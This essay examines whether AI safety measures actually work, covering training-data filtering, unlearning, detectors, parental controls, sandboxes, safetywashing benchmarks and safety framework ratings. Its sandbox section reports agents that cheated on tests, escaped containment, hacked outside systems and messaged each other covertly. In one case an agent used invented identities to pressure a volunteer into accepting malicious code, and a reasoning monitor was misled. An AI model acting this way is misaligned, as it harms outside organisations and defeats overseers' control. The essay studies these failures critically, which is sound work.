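In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that no one can uncover knowledge a model never learned. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

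Ten harmless examples could restore most of the knowledge that RMU, an unlearning method, had hidden. To give a filtered model the same knowledge, an attacker has to supply the dangerous material and train the model on it.

But filtering only limits what the model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and that an AI agent with a search engine could find some of it. Filtering therefore gives less protection against someone who already has the relevant papers. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter after training also can't fix it cheaply. These models were fairly small, and a more capable one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

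Filters also miss some dangerous documents. If a collection contains a million of them, a filter that catches 99.9% leaves a thousand. Nobody knows whether a thousand is few enough, and the answer probably depends on the subject. Kale and colleagues list this as an open problem for image models.

Image models raise a further difficulty because they can combine things they learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people with glasses, but none of blond people with glasses. The models could still draw blond people with glasses. The researchers chose these features as harmless stand-ins for combinations that would be illegal to generate. To prevent an unwanted combination by filtering training data alone, a developer might have to remove nearly all examples of one of its elements, which could make the model useless for many innocent purposes.

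Filtering training data looks more promising for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Some facts about pathogens are specialised enough to leave out, but a model needs much of the knowledge behind hacking to write and repair ordinary software, which is one of the main things people use AI for.

### A detector that was supposed to spot AI writing

AI-text detectors are meant to help teachers, publishers and others tell whether a person or a model wrote something. The US company Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company lacked evidence for that figure and that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. According to the FTC, Workado had said the detector could judge a wide range of writing, but the model behind it worked effectively only on academic text. The company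 agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence, and the FTC made the order final in August.

Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, ten of them written by a chatbot, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At the advertised 98% accuracy, it flags about ten chatbot essays and two student essays. At 53%, it flags about five chatbot essays and 42 student essays. A teacher who trusted the advertised figure would be considerably worse off than with no detector, because they would accuse dozens of innocent students and still miss half of the cheating.

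A buyer couldn't have calculated the 53% from the advertisement, but could have asked what kind of writing the 98% applied to. A single accuracy figure for all text should have raised suspicion, because accuracy varies with the text's length and subject, the model that wrote it and how much someone edited it afterwards.

### The limits on Grok's images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok often complied. After a public outcry, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

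The announcement contained no test results. Reuters reporters later gave Grok ordinary, clothed photographs of themselves and each other. Grok produced sexualised versions in most of their tests, even though they often told it that the person in the picture hadn't consented. Within days of the announcement, other journalists had found that a separate version of Grok still produced such images.

Despite these test results, the limits may have reduced the number of images that appeared publicly on X, where most victims and their acquaintances would have seen them. But nobody outside the company could compare how many abusive requests succeeded before and after the limits. The announcement also sounded broader than it was, because it covered only the Grok account on X, and people could reach Grok in other ways.

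Outsiders can't legally run such a test for sexual images of children. Kale and colleagues explain that intentionally generating these images is illegal in the United States, even to check a safeguard, so developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid testing. There are good reasons for the ban, but it means the public has to take claims about safeguards against one of the most serious harms largely on trust. Kale and colleagues propose that governments allow a few vetted institutions to do the testing.

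### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, restrict some content and receive alerts if the system detects signs of serious distress. OpenAI said at launch that someone trying to get around the controls could do so.

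Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tried the parental controls on his own family's devices and got around them within minutes. His test is good evidence that a motivated teenager could do the same, but it doesn't show how many teenagers would try. The controls may work reasonably well for younger children, or for families that have agreed on the rules. The warning sign was that the controls apply to a linked account and the teenager has to accept the link, so they work best for families in which the teenager is already willing to cooperate.

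There is little evidence on whether measures like this protect anyone. Saha and colleagues note that early researchers on young people's online safety favoured parental controls and monitoring, while later ones argued that restrictive tools damage trust between parents and children. If a teenager who feels watched moves to a different chatbot, the parent may receive fewer alerts and conclude that things have improved. The new chatbot could also be worse. In an evaluation cited by Saha and colleagues, researchers presented companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, with simulated teenage crises such as suicidal thoughts. The chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of cases and suggested suitable help in only 10%.

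A proper test of parental controls would follow families with and without them and record what the teenagers did on every service they used. That would be slow and intrusive, which may be one reason journalists have had to supply the evidence.

### Test environments that weren't sealed

Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it tasks in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers from which it shouldn't be able to affect anything else. They usually turn off the safeguards used on released models to see the most the model can do. That leaves isolation as one of the few protections, and in 2026 it failed at two leading developers.

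OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated its sandbox. In July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test found previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandbox used. The agents reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were trying to cheat by finding material related to their test.

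There had been several signs. Agents in training runs had used the same service to leave each other messages since 12 May, and one had reached the internet by 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of these signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI eventually rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The company has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

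OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which weren't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but the company used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring, so the monitors ought to catch this incident. How well they would catch a different one is still unknown.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests had left them connected, so they didn't need to escape. Nobody had checked the connection before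 the tests began, or monitored the runs in real time. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

This review was also incomplete. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In the follow-up, it says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. When researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now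 thinks its models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue with the task.

Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors caught them reliably. Another new set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's talk of a simulation also misled the monitor. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this failure, which is more informative than a clean result would have been.

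The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

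AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved. Confidence in any containment measure could become outdated in the same way. Thousands of uneventful runs with weaker models are good evidence that those models stay contained, or behave well when they can get out, but little evidence about a model that can find flaws its predecessors couldn't.

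### The signs these cases share

Three warning signs recur. Often only the designer had tested the measure. Sometimes the test measured what a model said, although the claim was about what it could do. Most often, the claim covered more situations than the test did. The table includes data filtering for comparison.

| Measure | Had only the designer tested it? | Did the test measure output instead of capability? | Did the claim outrun the test? |
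|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | Yes, at first | Mostly | Yes, two attack prompts stood for all attacks |
| Tamper-resistant open models | Yes, at first | No | Yes, slightly different attacks worked |
| Workado's text detector | Unclear | Not applicable | Yes, from academic text to all text |
| Limits on Grok's images | No results published | Unclear | Yes, from one account to Grok in general |
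| ChatGPT's parental controls | No results published | Unclear | Partly, though OpenAI admitted limits |
| OpenAI's sandbox | Apparently | No | Yes, the test had missed unknown flaws |
| Anthropic's test environment | Nobody had checked the connection | Not applicable | Yes, an instruction stood for a sealed network |
| AISI's open-internet tests | Yes | No | Yes, from older models to newer ones |
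| Filtered training data | Mostly | No | Less so, its designers reported the main gap |

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would fit in the first two rows, since most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The last row is a reason not to rely too heavily on the first sign. Data filtering held up better than the alternatives even though its designers did most of the testing. They tried harder than the other designers to break their own work. They gave the attacker dangerous text and a lot of training, whereas Li and colleagues had tried one automated attack on two prompts. Independent testing is valuable mainly because outsiders usually try harder, and a designer who tries equally hard can get much of the same benefit.

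These cases are also a biased sample, so they can't show what share of mitigations are hollow. Safeguards that work don't make headlines, and researchers get more attention for breaking a famous defence than for confirming that an obscure one holds. The list may also leave out many failures. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own.

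The bias affects the warning signs too. Imagine that 80 out of 100 measures have had no outside test, and that 20 of the 100 are hollow. If 16 of those 20 lack an outside test, this warning sign appears in 80% of the hollow measures and 80% of the working ones, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. To find out which signs predict failure, somebody would have to pick measures before knowing how they turned out, such as every safeguard the leading developers announced in a given year, and test them all.

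## Why do organisations favour measures that can be seen?

A developer can count blocked requests and banned accounts as soon as it turns on a filter, but attacks that never happened leave no record. If a manager prevents a disaster by cancelling a risky feature, colleagues will mostly notice that the feature is missing.

When a disaster is rare, waiting to see whether it happens is a poor way to tell whether a safeguard works. Suppose a working safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% if the safeguard works and 90% if it does nothing. A manager who starts with even odds that it works should be only 51% confident after ten years without one.

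Visible measures also protect people from blame. After an accident, a company can point to its filter and its test reports. A company that relied on a few good investigators has less to show, even if they prevented more harm. People can therefore come to prefer visible measures without intending to deceive anyone.

### When managers can measure only part of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay someone who has several tasks when some are easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

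In the simplest version of the model, the cost of working depends only on total effort. If t₁ is the effort that goes into a measured task and t₂ the effort that goes into an unmeasured one, the worker receives

Pay = β + α × (t₁ + random error)

where β is a fixed wage and α is the strength of the bonus. Moving an hour from the second task to the first leaves the worker just as tired and raises expected pay by α. Even a small bonus can therefore draw all the effort to the measured task. If people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it.

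An AI developer is in a similar position, because customers, investors and regulators reward it for the safety work they can see. Suppose its safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between improving a filter, which has a published score, and investigating suspicious accounts, which doesn't. If h hours of either activity prevent 10√h units of harm, an even split prevents about 141 units. Spending all 100 hours on the filter would raise the harm it prevents from about 71 units to 100, a 41% increase that the company could truthfully announce, even though the team's total would fall by 29%, from 141 units to 100.

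Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, opened his speech on safety cases with a joke about a similar problem. A nun puts a note beside the apples in a school cafeteria, telling pupils to take only one because God is watching. A pupil then puts a note beside the cookies: "Take all you want. God is watching the apples."

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a partial remedy, putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A developer could set targets for the people who build filters and pay its investigators a fixed salary with no quota of bans. This would stop individual investigators from drifting towards filter work, but the company could still hire ten filter engineers for every investigator, since outsiders would still judge it by its filters.

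The theory predicts what rewards encourage, but many safety researchers presumably care about more than rewards. Evidence on what developers do is limited. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving how models learn from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None of the 80 was about containing a model that its developer doesn't trust or risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

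That pattern fits the incentive argument only loosely. Another 19 papers were about how models work internally, a topic with much less obvious commercial value. Companies keep some research private, and researchers may have chosen human feedback because it looked promising. The count is also old now, and developers have since published a good deal about misbehaviour by their own agents.

### Audits that check the paperwork

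Outside AI, people have studied for decades how safety work can lose its connection to safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, for the idea that organisations can come to treat risk management as an end in itself. An auditor may be unable to judge whether a complicated system is safe, but can still check that the right documents exist.

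Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who gave evidence to an earlier inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. The inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Nimrod safety case had similar problems. The manufacturers took four years to write it, without any help from the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. It left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but officials still signed it off during a slide presentation.

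In an AI company, an audit of this kind might count the hours that a red team worked and confirm that a safety committee met. It wouldn't assess whether the red team was any good or whether the committee could have stopped the release. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without a veto among the signs of trouble in AI. They also doubt that appointing an official critic helps much by itself. In experiments, assigning a group member to play devil's advocate has limited effect if the others regard the dissent as a formality.

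In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when nothing justifies it. "Probative" means able to prove something. A test supports a claim of safety only if an unsafe system would be less likely to pass than a safe one. If 99% of safe systems and 97% of unsafe ones pass a test, a pass should raise someone's confidence that a system is safe from 50% to only 50.5%. A long report that ends in a pass may raise it much more.

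Even a good test is useless if a bad result wouldn't change anything. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank which showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank's risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss caused by rising rates, and the sale set off the run that destroyed it.

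An AI developer would be making a similar mistake if it chose its danger threshold after seeing the model's score, or commissioned tests after deciding to launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the safety practices of nine AI companies, contains a mild example. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Such tests could still persuade the company to withdraw a model, but they come too late to inform the decision to let staff use it. Anthropic did better in its trial of Mythos Preview with biologists. It said beforehand what result it would treat as notable, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

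*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020) presents the general problem to workplace inspectors in Australia, who often regulate management systems in the hope of making the work itself safer. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post that criticises Rae and Provan's approach, lists the four kinds of safety work they distinguish. The AI examples below are illustrations.

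| Kind of safety work | Purpose | What it might be at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that people value safety | A chief executive's speech about risk |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | A published report of safety tests |
| Administrative | Set rules and follow them | A policy on when to release a model |
| Physical | Change the working environment | Disconnecting a test system from the internet |

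Only the last kind lowers risk directly. The others can lower it by changing what people do, and a release policy that stops a dangerous launch may be worth more than any filter. But each can also continue for years without changing what anyone does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work, because this is so hard to measure. AI developers can't copy an older industry's procedures and assume somebody has tested them.

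### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A developer can also improve its safety scores without doing any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety. The paper examines how easily this could happen by checking whether more capable models automatically do better on popular safety benchmarks.

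They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they looked for the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation, so one number captured most of what made some models better than others. Each model's capabilities score is

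Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's standardised result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
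|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench requests | −31% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ | −37% |
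| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, two benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are hard to tell apart from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. A developer could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on honesty. The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to score worse, particularly when tested for the absence of dangerous knowledge.

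The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a common measure of it, the Brier score, has two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Another model is right 95% of the time and always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, but scores 0.05. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on general-knowledge questions, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

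One objection is that safety gains from general ability are still real. If a smarter model gives fewer people wrong medical advice, it prevents harm. Ren and colleagues accept that general ability can improve properties such as truthfulness, but say it also makes a model more dangerous if misused, so overall risk may not fall. They want safety research to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. This is a good argument about where to spend research money, but it doesn't show that a higher TruthfulQA score is worthless to users.

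The method also compares different models, whereas a safety researcher may want to compare one model before and after some treatment. A benchmark whose scores mostly follow ability across models could still work well for that. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often start with this kind of comparison and later abandon it. The choice of which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks also matters. Their list includes GPQA, a set of difficult science questions meant partly for experiments on supervising AI, and few people would mistake a high score on it for evidence of safety.

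The figures are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models. A measured correlation of 81% is compatible with a true value from about 62% to 91%, which would be high anywhere in that range. But a measured correlation of 40%, the level below which Ren and colleagues treat correlations as low, is compatible with a true value from about 2% to 68%. Many of the models also belong to the same families, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

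Checking the correlation guards against one kind of misleading score, but a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark trustworthy, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. They judged WMDP unlikely to be misused for safetywashing because more capable models do worse on it. Yet unlearning methods scored well on WMDP by hiding dangerous knowledge rather than removing it.

Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with general ability, but this doesn't seem to have become standard. The benchmarks have improved somewhat. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the team worked, now maintains a collection that covers calibration and honesty under pressure, and the Future of Life Institute uses it in its index. But in 2026 one of the institute's reviewers accused companies of "safety-washing", for presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when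 the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

### How outsiders rate the companies' promises

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and handle the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for every score.

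Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices their peers already use. The gap was widest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it will accept.

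The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers more than frameworks, using 37 indicators in six areas, including companies' testing, protection for whistleblowers and record of actual harm. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they liked. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

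| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Plans for existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

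Anthropic's framework earned 34% from one set of raters and a B- from the other. The raters assessed different versions of the framework, but most of the difference in scores probably comes from the standards they applied. Both ranked Anthropic first, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers are well known for similar concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. A strict panel would lower every company's grade without necessarily changing their order, so the ranking deserves more trust than the grades. The order could still be unfair. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, whose customers can add their own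 safety controls. Four of the nine companies, including Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers couldn't credit them for practices they kept private.

A more basic limitation is that both ratings depend heavily on documents. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a commitment is present, without judging its quality, and warn that companies may not do what they have written. A company could therefore raise its score by improving its documents alone. The institute likewise has to assume that official reports are truthful. If such ratings mattered a lot to investors or regulators, scoring well would become another measured task that draws effort from unmeasured ones.

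The documents also tend to be vague on the most important points. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who would be accountable. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so vague promises carry much less legal risk than precise ones.

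### Why the pledges got weaker

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One reviewer said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in 2025, often without a clear justification. Few outsiders can tell a sensible revision from a retreat if the company doesn't explain what it changed and why.

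Some companies cite their competitors as a reason not to pause. Suppose a careful developer's model causes 10 units of harm a year, and a rival's model would cause 20 with the same users. If the careful developer withdraws its model and 80% of its users switch to the rival's, harm rises to 16. The pause reduces harm only if fewer than half of them switch. This calculation leaves out the chance that a pause would persuade others to follow or give governments time to act, but a developer could sincerely believe that pausing alone would make things worse.

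But every developer can make the same argument, and if each will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a slowdown or a pause, but according to the index, they would want several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. Several frameworks also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors already offer, which could lower standards across the industry.

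The amount of protection lost by weakening the pledges depends on whether the companies would have kept the original ones. If a company had only a 10% chance of honouring its promise to pause, the promise provided a tenth of the protection it seemed to. Dropping it would then reduce safety only slightly, while removing a lot of false confidence. The old pledges may still have been useful inside the companies, because staff who wanted to delay a release could appeal to them.

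### What visible measures are good for

The companies had published their pledges, so outsiders noticed that the pledges had become weaker. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published framework, so they have no such pledge to break. If critics punished only broken promises, the safest course for a company would be to promise nothing. The index avoids creating this incentive by giving the four companies low grades for having no framework.

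Publishing a measure also lets competitors copy it. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to something, such as hiring outside auditors, others find it harder to claim it is impractical. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an interest in believing this, but more than half of the companies took part this time, after hardly any interest at the start.

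Routines can build useful habits too. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that some kinds of team training substantially improve safety, such as training that helps junior staff to challenge senior ones. Its value depends on whether the organisation has agreed in advance to act when somebody objects, though an observer might take the training for theatre. Despite what he found in the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

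### Does it mean anything if a measure is expensive?

Developers have given up money and convenience for safety. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers made its model considerably more expensive to run. The company restricted access to its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 and did not release a public version, with strong safeguards, until June. It also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

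Such costs show that a company is sincere only if they exceed what it expects to gain from looking safe. If a safeguard costs $50 million and the resulting trust is worth $80 million in sales, a company that cares nothing about safety will still pay for it. Restricting a model may bring publicity as well as lose customers. The lost Pentagon contract seems better evidence of sincerity, although it too may have won Anthropic some admirers. The most convincing spending would be on something that brings no publicity, but outsiders would rarely hear about it.

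A safeguard that a company sincerely defends may also have little effect. The index reports that journalists later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic may have accepted a loss to defend those limits, but a company that can't see how a customer uses its model will struggle to know what the limits prevent.

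Cost is an even poorer guide to how well a technical safeguard works. OpenAI's huge automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol missed some that a few skilled testers found. Anthropic's newer classifiers are far cheaper to run than its first ones and have let fewer attacks through in testing.

Some of the most useful measures may cost almost nothing. OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This rule needs no new technology, and if staff follow it when a deadline is close, it could prevent more harm than an expensive monitor whose alerts they can overrule.

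## What evidence should outsiders ask for?

Outsiders usually can't run a fair test of a company's filter or watch its staff respond to an alert. They depend on evidence that the company publishes or lets somebody else collect, but they can still be choosy about what they accept. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers, each of which makes it harder to be vague.

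| Step | What the developer writes down | What it can no longer leave vague |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirements | What the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind | Who has to be stopped, and from doing what |
| Plan the safeguards | Those that block harmful output, those that keep attackers out, and those that keep the others effective over time | Which measure should do the work |
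| Document the evidence | Red-team results, fixed tests and automated attacks, with third parties gathering or checking some of it | How anybody knows that the safeguards work |
| Plan regular reassessment | When and how it will test again | How long the results stay valid |
| Decide whether this is enough | An argument that the evidence and the plan meet the requirements | Why it considers the results good enough |

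The first step probably matters most. A policy that forbids users from launching cyberattacks applies to users, so the developer can't pass or fail it. The Institute would turn it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from launching such attacks with the model. "Our filter blocks 99% of harmful requests" isn't such a requirement, because it leaves out who the filter must stop and what they are trying to do.

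The steps don't set a pass mark, so a developer can honestly meet an easy requirement that it chose for itself. Readers should therefore look at the requirement before the results. The steps also don't cover theft of the model, and a thief could run a stolen copy without any filter.

### Results with and without the safeguards

The evidence should cover the model both with and without its safeguards. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI analysis by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), most companies in mid-2025 reported only one or the other.

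If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, outsiders can't tell how much harm a jailbreak would do. Suppose two models with safeguards each give useful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. Without safeguards, the first would give useful answers to 4% and the second to 80%, so a jailbreak of the second would yield up to 20 times as many useful answers as a jailbreak of the first.

If a company publishes only the results of testing a model without its safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards work. This is easy to overlook while the model is too weak to be dangerous. The company may then use the same untested safeguards on a much stronger successor.

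A small case study by Bowen and colleagues shows both problems. They had no access to unguarded models, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests to test refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly. The knowledge test alone would not have separated GPT-4o from o1, and the refusal test alone would not have separated o1 from Gemini. The models are now old, and Bowen and colleagues chose their risk thresholds only for illustration.

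Practice has improved somewhat since then. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside biology and cybersecurity organisations tested its models with and without safeguards. A developer that doesn't want to publish exact scores for an unguarded model can still disclose whether the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, which Bowen and colleagues would accept as a minimum.

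### A common standard for biology

Each developer still chooses its own tests, so companies are hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), a report published by the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to fix this.

Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. They would also report, in a standard way, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward.

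Developers can tune their filters to a shared benchmark if they know the questions. If the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them.

The report also recommends a separate judgement for each major way a developer offers the model. Suppose 95% of harmful requests go through an app whose filter blocks 99% of them, and 5% go through a partner's platform that blocks 40%. On average, 96% of harmful requests are blocked, but anyone who knows about the partner's platform can choose to use it instead of the app.

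Requirements would rise as a model provides more biological uplift, even within the same capability tier. Anthropic may have been right to release Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before, but under this recommendation it would also have had to specify how much additional uplift would call for stronger ones. Developers would report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

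The remaining recommendations, which concern legitimate science, would give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions and more oversight. If this works, a developer can make its public filter stricter, because a virologist blocked by the filter could still get access through vetting.

The GovAI report says that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring. It outlines how to combine all of these into overall "safeguard levels". A single level would be convenient for regulators, but it could hide a weak spot, just as the 96% average does.

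### Who does the checking?

| Who checks | Main advantage | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | They can see everything and test early | Their employer wants to launch |
| Paid red teams | They are skilled and may know how the defence works | The client pays and may control publication |
| Bounty programmes | Many people try different ideas | The developer grades the entries and often requires secrecy |
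| Government institutes | They have no commercial stake in the result | They often need the developer's consent |
| Embedded evaluators | They can follow training, internal use and decisions | The developer lets them in and limits what they see |

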